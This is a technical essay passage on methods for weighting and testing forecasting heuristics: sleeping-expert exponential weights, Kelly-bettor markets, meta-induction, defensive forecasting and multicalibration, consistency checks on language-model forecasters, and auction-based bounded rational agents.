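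The method doesn't need a further level to judge its heuristics. A rule that combines two other heuristics can join the pool, and the agent scores it the same way. Apart from running the heuristics, the agent does only a few multiplications for each one.

### Heuristics that apply only to some questions

The heuristic "Trust the shortcut on even numbers" gives no forecast for odd numbers, so the agent can't calculate the heuristic's total loss over all questions. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues extend the method to such heuristics, which they call specialists. A specialist is called awake on questions where it gives a forecast and asleep on the others.

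One version of their method uses log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% loses 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The agent averages the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, using their weights. If the event happens, it multiplies each of these weights by

the specialist's forecast ÷ the combined forecast.

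If the event does not happen, it uses the probabilities of the event not happening instead. The weights of sleeping specialists stay the same. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, explains this by treating a sleeping specialist's forecast as equal to the combined forecast of the specialists that are awake, so its weight is multiplied by 1.

For example, suppose three heuristics start with a weight of 1/3 each. One gives 99% on even-numbered questions, one gives 60% on odd-numbered questions, and one always gives 80%. The first gives 99% rather than 100% because a forecast of 100% would have an infinite log loss if it were ever wrong. On question 2, the odd-number rule makes no forecast, and the combined forecast is 89.5%. When the guess turns out to be right, the even-number rule's weight rises to 0.369 and the general rule's falls to 0.298.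 Twenty such updates alone would make the even-number rule's weight about 70 times the general rule's.

By Freund and colleagues' theorem, the agent's total log loss is at most ln N more than a given specialist's on the questions where that specialist is awake. For a pool of 1,000 specialists, this is about 6.9, however many questions there are. The bound doesn't grow because, with log loss and η = 1, the total weight is multiplied by exactly e^(−ℓ) on each question, without the η²/8 term that added up in the earlier proof.

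If the even and odd rules are both in a pool of 1,000, then by the theorem the agent loses at most 12.4 more than the two rules together. Over 1,000 questions, the two rules lose about 342, so the agent loses at most about 354, while the constant forecast of 80% loses about 500. If the shortcut's accuracy stays close to its long-run average, the agent's total loss must fall below the constant forecast's within about 80 questions.

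Specialists can also greatly reduce computation. Freund and colleagues consider predicting each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the previous five. Five digits can form 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or more than 4 billion, tables that give a prediction for every pattern. Their method uses 64 specialists, one for each combination of pattern and prediction, instead of weighting every table. Only two specialists are awake at a time, and the bound is exactly the same.

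Specialists also help when a good heuristic stops working. Suppose heuristic A is right on the first 5,000 questions, while B is wrong on half of them. After that, A is always wrong and B is always right. Their total losses become equal only after another 2,500 questions, and ordinary exponential weights will mostly follow A until then. Freund and colleagues fix this with specialists that each follow one heuristic for a particular stretch of questions. There are infinitely many such stretches, but the agent needs to store only one weight per heuristic. For 1,000 heuristics, 10,000 questions and one change of best heuristic, their bound on the extra log loss is about 60. The agent does not need to know in advance when or how often the best heuristic will change.

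### A market that does the same calculation

A simple betting market can adjust the weights by moving money between bettors. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study bettors who choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This is the Kelly rule. If a bettor gives an event probability p and the price is m, the share of its wealth that it stakes is

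- (p − m)/(1 − m) on the event, if p is higher than m
- (m − p)/m against the event, if p is lower than m.

When these bets balance, the price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. For example, if A and B each have half the money and give probabilities of 90% and 50%, the price is 70 cents. A stakes two-thirds of its wealth on the event and B stakes two-sevenths of its wealth against it. If the event happens, A's share of the money rises to 64%, and the price of the next such event is about 76 cents.

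A bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. These factors follow from Bayes' rule, and Freund and colleagues use them for specialists that are awake.

The guarantee has a very short proof. Suppose bettor i starts with a share wᵢ of the money, its total log loss is Lᵢ, and the market's is L. Multiplying the factors together shows that the bettor ends with wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). No bettor can have more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

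L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If a bettor starts with a thousandth of the money, the market's total loss again exceeds the bettor's by at most 6.9. Suppose the market is on the shortcut's even-numbered guesses, and this bettor always gives each guess a 99% chance of being right. Each time the price is 80 cents, the market loses 0.21 more than the bettor, so this can happen on at most 32 questions.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors that started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs about the probability of a repeated event. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, although no bettor changed its belief. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those that gave it a probability of about two-thirds.

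They also tried a more cautious rule in which each bettor staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount. The price then followed recent results more closely, and a result from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as a new one. This made the price noisier, but it should also help the market respond when a heuristic stops working.

This market is much easier to run than LIA, which keeps its traders' weights fixed and has to search for prices. Here each bettor gives a probability for one event at a time, and each bet settles before the next, so the price is just a weighted average of those probabilities.

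### Meta-induction and Hume's problem

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results about exponential weights to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume asked what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. We can't answer that such expectations have usually been right, because that assumes their past success will continue.

In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction is the best method, whether or not it works. He argued that induction succeeds if nature is uniform, and that no other method can succeed if it isn't. Wesley Salmon found a flaw in this argument, which Bakshi (2025) describes in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*. An oracle could foresee events even in an irregular world. Reichenbach thought induction could then learn to rely on the oracle, but he did not show how.

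Schurz's method, meta-induction, applies induction to prediction methods by giving more weight to those that have done well. Copying only the most successful method so far can fail. Suppose there are two methods, and whichever is ahead always gets the next question wrong while the other gets it right. Each is right about half the time, but an agent that copies the leader is always wrong. Exponential weights avoids this failure because its bound holds for every sequence.

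Schurz first proves mathematically that, in any possible world, meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as the best method whose forecasts and record the agent can see. He then adds the empirical premise that ordinary induction has so far done better than rivals such as fortune-telling. Meta-induction therefore favours ordinary induction, and Schurz argues that this is not circular because the proof assumes nothing about the future.

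### Objections to meta-induction

Bakshi grants the first step and challenges the second. One problem is that we must know which methods count as induction before we can say that induction has a good record. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested using John Norton's theory that local facts about a subject determine which inductive inferences are good.

Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference, because a principle about crystals supported it. But the inference did not yet have a better record than its rivals, so meta-induction would not have favoured it. This disagreement is a problem for Schurz's answer to Hume, but an agent with a pool of heuristics can still score each one without deciding whether it is inductive.

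Bakshi also raises the problem that many methods have the same record as ordinary induction so far but will disagree with it later. For example, a heuristic might predict that the shortcut is right on even numbers up to question 1,000 and wrong on even numbers after that. Its record is identical to that of the plain even-number rule up to question 1,000. Schurz proposes leaving such methods out of the pool because they are more complex, but Bakshi objects that a preference for simple methods already assumes something about the world.

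Schurz has another reply, based on a result like the one for specialists that follow a heuristic for a stretch of questions. If the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of questions, an agent that keeps records only for its basic methods can do nearly as well as the best sequence of switches between them. The agent can therefore cope with methods that switch, but the result gives no reason to prefer the plain rule on question 1,002.

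Bakshi's objection therefore seems right about Hume's problem, but it does little harm to the agent. If the two rules start with equal weights and give 99% and 1% on question 1,002, the combined forecast is 50%. The agent loses about 0.7 in log loss, and once the answer is known, whichever rule was right has 99% of the weight.

Another criticism is that people disagree about the record. Most of what we know about the past comes from testimony, and many people who trust prophecy believe that it has often succeeded. Herodotus says that King Croesus tested several oracles by sending messengers to ask what he was doing on a particular day. The oracle at Delphi correctly described a tortoise and a lamb boiling in a bronze cauldron, so Croesus trusted it when deciding whether to attack Persia. He was using meta-induction, and anyone who believes the story has some reason to trust the oracle too.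 Someone who rejects the story because nobody can foresee such things is assuming that ordinary induction is reliable.

Schurz answers that a report of such an event counts only if others can reproduce the event or several independent witnesses confirm it, and he knows of no miracle report that meets this standard. He adds that different religions report miracles that cannot all be genuine. The standard is reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it, but it does not come from the theorem about meta-induction. The shortcut example avoids this difficulty because a completed computation determines each score. An agent that learns about a heuristic's record from other people still has to decide which reports to accept.

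### How a fixed pool fails

An agent can have low regret and still forecast poorly. If the best heuristic in the pool always forecasts 80%, the agent can have almost no regret while losing 0.16 per question, even though a rule that used the even-odd split would lose only 0.12. The agent cannot tell from the scores that a better rule is missing.

The agent can at least detect a very poor pool by including a heuristic that always gives 50%. That heuristic loses 0.25 per question whatever the answers are, so if nothing else in the pool does clearly better, the agent needs new heuristics. It can add one later by treating it as a specialist that has been asleep until then, if the agent has kept some weight in reserve. Someone has to think of the new heuristic first, though, which isn't necessary with LIA.

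A fixed pool also does not enforce logical relations between questions. If the only specialist awake on φ gives it 70%, and the only one awake on "not φ" gives it 60%, the agent's two probabilities add up to 130%. In logical induction, a trader could profit by selling both sentences. That trader has no forecast of its own for the agent to score, so it cannot join the pool. To use it, the agent needs a method that lets traders react to the combined forecast.

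The method also fails if answers arrive too late. Suppose the agent learns each answer just before it faces the question 1,000 places later. It could run 1,000 copies of exponential weights and give each copy every thousandth question, so that each copy gets an answer before its next forecast. Over 10,000 questions, each copy would see only ten. With 1,000 heuristics, the copies' bounds add up to about 5,900, or 0.59 per question, which is more than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% loses.

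If the answer to question n arrives on day 2ⁿ and the agent faces one question a day, it will have only 13 answers after 10,000 days. Even if all 1,000 heuristics guessed yes or no at random, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one had a perfect record. The agent can recognise this problem by counting the forecasts it has scored.

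## A cheaper method: pricing against a limited set of critics

A heuristic in a fixed pool has to make its own forecasts, so the pool excludes heuristics that only notice flaws in the agent's forecasts. In logical induction, such a heuristic can bet against the agent's prices. An agent can still use these heuristics with much less computation if it only has to set prices that a small class of traders can't exploit.

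A stricter time limit for traders would make prices easier to compute but leave some patterns unlearned. If traders on day n could use only a number of steps proportional to n, the argument that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time would show only that the prices cannot be computed in roughly linear time. But LIA would still have to work through an endless list of programs, most of them useless. The agent saves much more computation by writing out a short list of traders, or critics, that its forecasts must withstand.

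### Setting a price that one critic cannot beat

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game with one yes-or-no question per round:

1. The critic announces how many shares it will buy at each possible price p. Write S(p) for this order, with a negative number for a sale. The order must vary continuously with the price.
2. The forecaster announces a probability p.
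3. The answer arrives, and the critic gains S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

As with MarketMaker and a single sentence, continuity means the forecaster can always prevent the critic from gaining. It chooses a price at which the critic's order is zero. If there is no such price, it chooses 1 when the critic buys at every price and 0 when the critic sells at every price. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the idea to Levin and notes that two other groups later rediscovered it.

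The forecaster can find this price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, as MarketMaker could for a single sentence. Each halving takes one evaluation of the order, and after 20 halvings the remaining interval is less than a millionth wide. The forecaster doesn't need to check any plausible worlds.

### Giving each critic an account

The agent can withstand many critics by adding up their orders and setting a price at which the combined order cannot gain. Suppose it gives 1,000 critics a tenth of a cent each, and no critic may place an order that could lose more than it has. Together the critics start with $1 and never gain, so no single critic can ever have more than $1, or 1,000 times its starting money, whatever the answers turn out to be. Vovk and colleagues measure how badly the forecaster has done by how much a critic's money grows.

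In the shortcut example, one critic could bet on even-numbered questions that the shortcut's guess is right. Suppose the critic always orders half as many shares as it has dollars. Whenever the price is 80 cents or less, it gains at least 20 cents a share, or 10% of its money. Since 1.1⁷³ is more than 1,000, this can happen at most 72 times. The limit is the same for all 1,000 critics, whereas in LIA it depends on the trader's place on an infinite list.

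A critic can also respond to the agent's forecast, just as a trader can bet that the market is too cautious whenever it favours the shortcut. The agent takes the critic's response into account as it searches for a price, so the critic doesn't need a forecast of its own.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

Withstanding critics is only useful if the critics look for important flaws. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with an agent that only aims to make its average forecast match the fraction of answers that are yes. It needs one critic, whose order is the sum of all past errors y − p. This order doesn't depend on today's forecast, so the agent always forecasts 0 or 1. If it starts at 0 and chooses 0 whenever the errors sum to zero, each later forecast repeats the previous answer.

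After 10,000 questions, the average forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of the true fraction. Vovk and colleagues say of forecasts like these that the forecaster "fulfils his task too well". But suppose the agent faces only the shortcut's odd-numbered questions, where 60% of the guesses are right and the order of right and wrong guesses doesn't help predict the next one. Repeating the previous result is wrong about 48% of the time, for an average squared loss of 0.48. A constant forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25.

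A better test is calibration at every level, so that about 70% of the answers are yes when the forecast is about 70%. To test one level, a critic bets only when the forecast is close to it. Vovk and colleagues combine many such critics into a single order:

S(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + … + K(p, pₙ₋₁)(yₙ₋₁ − pₙ₋₁).

Here p₁ is the first forecast, y₁ is its answer, and so on. K is near 1 when the two forecasts are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. For each candidate price p, the order therefore shows whether past forecasts near p were too low or too high. The agent chooses a price where these errors cancel.

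They tested this method on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts a probability close to the fraction of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but paused near 50%, as though the original random sequence might return.

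No method can be exactly calibrated on every sequence. In an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, the answer is yes exactly when the forecast is below 50%, as with the sentence χ. Against these answers, the forecasts of Vovk and colleagues' method approach 50%, where critics with continuous orders place nearly the same order whichever side of 50% the forecast is on. To satisfy critics that respond to sharp thresholds, the agent can round its forecasts at random, for example rounding 87.5% to 85% or 90% with equal probability. Perdomo and Recht show that this gives approximate calibration at every rounded level with high probability, as long as the answers don't depend on the outcome of the rounding.

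### Larger classes of critics

Perdomo and Recht give a general method that handles long lists of critics. Let x be what the agent knows about the current question, and let Φⱼ(x, p) be the number of shares that critic j would buy at price p. Write Gⱼ for the critic's total gain so far, which is negative if it has lost money. The agent sets its price against the combined order

S(p) = G₁Φ₁(x, p) + G₂Φ₂(x, p) + ….

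A critic that has gained or lost a lot therefore has a large influence on the price. Losses move the price in the opposite direction from gains, because they show that the agent's forecasts err the other way.

To see why this works, add up the squares of all the totals. When a new answer arrives, the sum becomes

old sum + 2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)² × (Φ₁² + Φ₂² + …).

The agent chose p so that the middle term is never positive. If the squared orders on each question add up to at most M², the sum grows by at most M² per question. After T questions the sum is at most M²T, so no critic has gained or lost more than M√T.

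Suppose there are 1,000 critics, each orders at most one share, and at most ten place orders on any question. Then M² is 10, and after 10,000 questions no critic has gained more than $316, or about 3 cents per question. If all 1,000 could bet on every question, the limit would be about 32 cents per question, which is too loose to be useful. This method therefore works best with critics that apply to only a few questions each.

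The agent keeps one running total per critic, so even if it evaluates all 1,000 critics at each of 20 candidate prices, it needs only 20,000 evaluations per question. Perdomo and Recht point out that the price can be approximate, as long as the remaining order is small enough. If the order changes very steeply with the price, the agent needs a few more halvings.

The agent can even handle infinitely many critics if a formula gives their combined order. One such formula uses

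K(p, p′) = ½ min(p, p′)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − p′)² + 5/6

in the sum over past errors. It covers every critic that orders between 0 and 1 share and whose order changes by at most one cent's worth of a share for each cent that the price changes. Over T questions, none of these critics gains more than 2√T dollars, or 2 cents per question after 10,000 questions. The cost is that the agent has to compare each candidate price with all its earlier forecasts. Answering 10,000 questions with 20 halvings each takes about a billion comparisons, which is practical on an ordinary computer.

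Perdomo and Recht also apply the approach to heuristics that make forecasts. They weight the heuristics much as exponential weights does, then search for a forecast at which the weighted total of past and present regrets would be the same whether the answer is yes or no. For squared loss and N heuristics, the agent's total regret is at most half of ln N. With 1,000 heuristics, this limit is about 3.5 for any number of questions, whereas the general theorem about exponential weights gives a limit of 186 for 10,000 questions.

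The same limit holds if the heuristics' forecasts depend on the agent's, which Vovk calls "second-guessing". The set of heuristics can therefore include one such as "move the agent's forecast a tenth of the way towards 50%". As before, the heuristic's forecast must vary continuously with the agent's.

### Multicalibration

A calibrated forecast can still miss a useful pattern. A constant forecast of 80% for the shortcut's guesses is perfectly calibrated, but it misses the difference between even and odd numbers. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring the forecasts to be calibrated on every group in a chosen family. The groups can overlap, so the family might include even numbers, multiples of three and numbers ending in 7.

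The method for long lists of critics can approximate this. The agent chooses forecast levels 5 percentage points apart and creates one critic for every combination of group and level. With 100 groups and 21 levels, there are 2,100 critics. Each critic bets only on questions in its group. It orders one share when the forecast equals its level, and the order shrinks linearly to zero as the forecast moves to the next level on either side. At a forecast of 82%, the critic for 80% orders 0.6 shares and the critic for 85% orders 0.4.

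Most of these critics place no order on any given question. If a question belongs to ten groups, only 20 critics can place an order at any given price, so the agent evaluates about 400 orders over 20 halvings. The squares of the two orders for each group add up to at most 1, so M² is at most 10 if no question belongs to more than ten groups. In that case, no critic has gained or lost more than $316 after 10,000 questions.

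This is enough to find the split between even and odd numbers. If the agent gave 80% to all 5,000 even-numbered questions, the critic for even numbers at 80% would gain 20 cents on each, or $1,000 in total, which the limit doesn't allow. But the limit is useless for a group with only 100 questions, since a critic can't gain more than $100 on them. An agent that adds many small groups to its list may get almost no protection on any of them.

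Perdomo and Recht say that defensive forecasting can also produce multicalibrated forecasts from a fixed set of n randomly sampled examples, with error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The agent runs the online method on the examples in order, which gives a slightly different forecasting rule after each one. For a new question, it picks one of these rules at random.

### What the listed critics miss

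A forecast can satisfy every critic on the list and still have errors that a critic not on the list could exploit. Suppose the shortcut's guesses on odd-numbered questions are always right when the number ends in 1, 3 or 5, and always wrong when it ends in 7 or 9, so that they are right 60% of the time. An agent whose only groups are the even and odd numbers can assign 60% to the shortcut's guess on every odd-numbered question and satisfy all its critics, with an average squared loss of 0.24 on those questions. A critic that used the last digit could gain an average of 48 cents a share. Logical induction already includes that critic, although it might take a very long time to have any effect, whereas with a limited set someone has to think of the critic and add it.

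Forecasts that contain no information can also pass a badly chosen test. Suppose the agent must announce a time limit for each computation, and 90% of the computations must finish within their limits. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that would pass this test without any knowledge of the computations. It announces the longest possible time whenever the success rate so far is 90% or less, and the shortest possible time otherwise. The success rate quickly approaches 90%, but none of the limits is useful. Testing the success rate separately for each announced limit would prevent this, because computations would always finish within the longest limit and never within the shortest. Testing each group of questions separately would not be enough, since the agent could track a success rate for each group and still announce only the longest or shortest time.

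Late answers cause the same difficulty as for a fixed pool, because the agent cannot update a critic's total until it knows the answer. A logical inductor can reward a trader that holds both φ and "not φ" before either is proven, because it values unsettled trades in every plausible world, which defensive forecasting does not do.

The agent can also price only one question at a time. Suppose it has already given φ a probability of 70% and now has to price "not φ". A critic can buy "not φ" below 30 cents and sell it above that. This pushes the two probabilities towards a total of 100%, but if 70% was a poor estimate, the second price will be poor too, because the critic can't go back and correct the first.

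*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theory to questions with several possible answers. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general result by Takemura, in which the forecaster announces probabilities for a set of outcomes and the critic's money still never increases. An agent could use this to assign probabilities to several sentences together, treating each consistent combination of true and false as one outcome. Its probabilities would then be logically consistent. But 20 unrelated sentences have about a million combinations, and halving an interval no longer finds the forecast. In 2005, Vovk and colleagues listed efficient methods for such cases as a topic for further research.

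### Testing consistency before the answers arrive

An agent can check some of its forecasts without waiting for the answers. If it gives 50% to φ and 60% to "not φ", at least one forecast is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could be sure of making.

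Their trader moves the forecaster's probability for a sentence from p to q. It earns ln(q/p) dollars if the sentence is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, with negative amounts counting as losses. In the example, the trader does best by moving φ to about 45% and "not φ" to about 55%. If φ is true, it loses 10.7 cents on the first sentence and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If φ is false, it gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. The trader makes about 1 cent either way, so the violation is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failing a check.

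The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 89% for φ and 1% for "not φ" also miss a total of 100% by ten percentage points, but the violation is about 0.057. This makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more in a bet than the difference between 50% and 60%.

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules. Besides the rule for negations, these included:

- Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
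- The probability of "P and Q" should equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.
- The probability of P should equal the average of its probabilities given Q and given "not Q", weighted by how likely Q is.

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. A model then wrote the related questions, and another check removed those that did not have the intended logical relation. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. All the original questions had known answers, so they could also measure accuracy by average squared loss.

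The models were often inconsistent. On the questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the checks that used two wordings of the same question. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total violation and squared loss was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions.

The rule for "P and Q" was a much better guide to accuracy than the negation rule, with correlations of 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second. The negation rule's correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing it is weak evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. These results support using some of these checks to compare forecasters, but do not show that making a forecaster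 more consistent will make it more accurate.

### Whether repairing inconsistency helps

Paleka and colleagues tested this directly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it a question and a related one, then replaced its forecast for the first with the value the trader would have moved it to. One round doesn't guarantee consistency. If three successive rewordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, repairing the first forecast using the second gives about 55%, and repairing the second using the third gives about 65%, so the repaired forecasts still disagree. They therefore repeated the process up to four times. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds.

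| Rule used for the repair | Failures of that rule | Average violation over all ten rules | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | fell from 43% to 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings | fell from 27% to 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and two wordings | fell from 43% to 6% and from 27% to 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Average given Q and "not Q" | fell from 27% to 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

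Each repair reduced violations of the rule it targeted, but only two of the four improved accuracy, and only slightly. Repairing negations made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the average violation of the rule for "P and Q". Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

One likely reason is that each repair is a kind of average. Averaging the answers to two wordings of a question should help because it removes some random variation. Averaging in the answer to a negated question helps only if the model forecasts negated questions about as well as the original ones, and the loss of accuracy suggests that it didn't.

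Consistency also doesn't determine how high or low the forecasts are. An agent that gives every question 50% satisfies all three rules used for repairs but has a squared loss of 0.25. In logical induction, traders that bet on the answers set the level of the forecasts, but the repair process has no equivalent to these traders.

The checks are still useful when the answers are years away, and Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028. A large violation shows that some forecasts are wrong, though not which ones. But using the checks to correct forecasts can be expensive. One round with all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, at an estimated cost of $2,500. For training a model to be consistent, Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing a few checks at random for each question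 instead.

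## Choosing heuristics for action by auction

The methods so far judge heuristics by their forecasts, but an agent usually wants heuristics to help it decide what to do. Accurate beliefs are not enough for this, because thinking uses time and computing power, and the agent sees only the result of the choice it makes. A driver who takes the motorway never learns how long the back road would have taken that morning, so she can't score a heuristic that recommended it. In an auction, heuristics bid for control of the agent's next choice, so the agent only has to score the advice it follows.

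### How a good market can lead to bad choices

The obvious way to act on a logical inductor's beliefs is to use them to estimate the reward from each option, conditional on the agent taking it, and then take the option with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant shows that this can fail even when the choice is between $5 and $10.

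Traders bet on what each option would pay through conditional contracts, which return the stake if the agent doesn't take that option. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10 each day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 would pay nothing. This pushes the expected reward for the $10 close to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader gets its stake back and makes the same bet the next day. Nobody can profit by correcting the mistake, because contracts about the $10 never pay out. The agent therefore takes the $5 every time, even though the market satisfies the logical induction criterion.

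In this example the agent could prove that the $10 pays more, but in most decisions it can't find such a proof in time. Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes an option whenever the market's probability that it will do so is below a small threshold, ε. The market then learns what the $10 pays, and the agent takes the $10 nearly every time.

Garrabrant objects that even a rare bad action could be disastrous, and that an action may have different results when the agent is exploring. For example, suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus $100 times the probability the market gave to its taking the $5. An agent that always took the $5 would receive about $105. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on exploration days the bonus is the same whichever amount the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent ends up with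 little more than $10.

The other obstacle is information that an agent would do better not to act on. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 after seeing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor does not know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 when the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which averages $57.50. But once the agent sees a 0, taking the $5 earns it less than taking the $10, so it learns to take the $10 every time and averages $10.

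A Bayesian agent could avoid this by choosing a policy using the beliefs it held before it saw the bit. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to go back to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this approach with logical uncertainty. He says the problem is common in practice. Poker players, for example, gain by not letting their actions depend too obviously on their cards.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

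*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem of untaken actions by never using the rewards those actions would have given. The agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. A *hypothesis* recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward for taking it. Heuristics for action, including heuristics about when to follow other heuristics, fit this form easily.

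The agent holds an auction for every decision:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every active hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In logical induction, a heuristic is useful if it can correct the prices, whereas in the auction it is useful if following it yields at least the promised reward.

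For example, if we divide the points in the shortcut example by 10, a right answer earns 1 and running the computation first leaves 0.7. The agent faces three odd-numbered questions, where the shortcut is right 60% of the time. Hypothesis A recommends the computation and promises 0.7. Hypothesis B recommends the shortcut and promises 0.9, which is too much. Each hypothesis starts with 1 and gets an allowance of 0.05 per round.

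| Round | A's bid | B's bid | Result | A's money afterwards | B's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | shortcut is right, reward 1 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | shortcut is wrong, reward 0 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | computation, reward 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.35 |

B gains from a lucky guess in round 1, but in round 2 it pays 0.9 and gets nothing back. Its promised reward is still 0.9 in round 3, but it can bid only 0.30, so A takes control. B's allowance brings it to 0.75 after eight more rounds, and it wins round 12. The agent then tests the shortcut again and loses 0.1 on average, because the shortcut earns 0.6 and the computation 0.7. In the full method, the allowances shrink over time, so these tests become rarer but never stop.

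### What the agent must achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues define a *boundedly rational inductive agent* by two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. Across those tests, the total of reward minus promise must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

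An agent could meet the first condition by always taking the worst option and expecting little from it. The second condition rules this out, because a hypothesis that recommends a better option and doesn't overestimate the reward will have a good record, and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum x or a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the known sum and promises x, which is exactly what the agent receives if it follows the recommendation. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, taking the digit earns slightly more than this hypothesis promises on average. The agent's estimate of its reward must therefore approach at least the larger of x and ½. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it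 must also earn at least that much, so it must take the digit when x is below ½ and the known sum when x is above ½.

The same reasoning solves the choice between $5 and $10. The heuristic "take the $10" always yields the promised $10, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

The hidden-bit problem remains, because the agent can't keep to the best policy, which would average $57.50. One hypothesis could promise $10 for taking the $10 when the bit is 0, and another could promise almost $110 for taking it when the bit is 1. Both would have good records, so the agent's estimates would have to average almost $60, which is more than it would receive under that policy. Oesterheld and colleagues aim only for the best reward on the present decision, regardless of its effect on later ones.

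### Why promises matter

A simpler method would follow whichever heuristic has earned the highest average reward. This can mislead the agent if it tests different heuristics on different kinds of decisions. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, each option is a number, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. The best rule is to pick the largest. But if the agent tests this rule mostly when every number is below ½, and tests a worse rule when larger numbers are available, the worse rule will have the higher average. Having heuristics promise a reward for each decision avoids this problem, since "pick the largest number" can promise exactly what it will earn each time.

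The agent could also try to limit its regret, as in exponential weights. This requires estimating the rewards that untaken options would have given, which algorithms for this setting, such as Exp4, do by choosing partly at random. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that low regret can mean low reward. Suppose the agent takes the first of two options with probability p, and that the first option gives a reward of ¼ + p/2 while the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets ¾ per round and has a regret of ¼ per round. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but gets only ¼ per round.

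This is a good objection when rewards depend on the agent's own probabilities. In most ordinary decisions the rewards don't depend on them, and in those cases a regret bound is more useful because it covers a definite number of rounds.

### How long the auction takes

The auction needs far less computation than LIA, because the agent only has to run the hypotheses and find the highest bid. Suppose each hypothesis takes O(g(t)) steps in round t, meaning at most a constant multiple of g(t) once t is large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can then run in

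O(g(t) × q(t)) steps,

where q(t) grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. If q(t) is log₂ log₂ t, for example, it is only about 4.3 in round one million.

An agent that has to consider every hypothesis that runs in O(g(t)) must itself take longer than that. If it also ran in O(g(t)), a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis again and again without ever testing it, which breaks the second condition.

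The small extra factor comes from adding hypotheses slowly. If q(t) = log₂ log₂ t limits the number of active hypotheses, only four can be active in round one million, and a fifth can be added only after about four billion rounds. An agent with a short list of heuristics could activate them all at the start, but the guarantee would then no longer cover every fast hypothesis.

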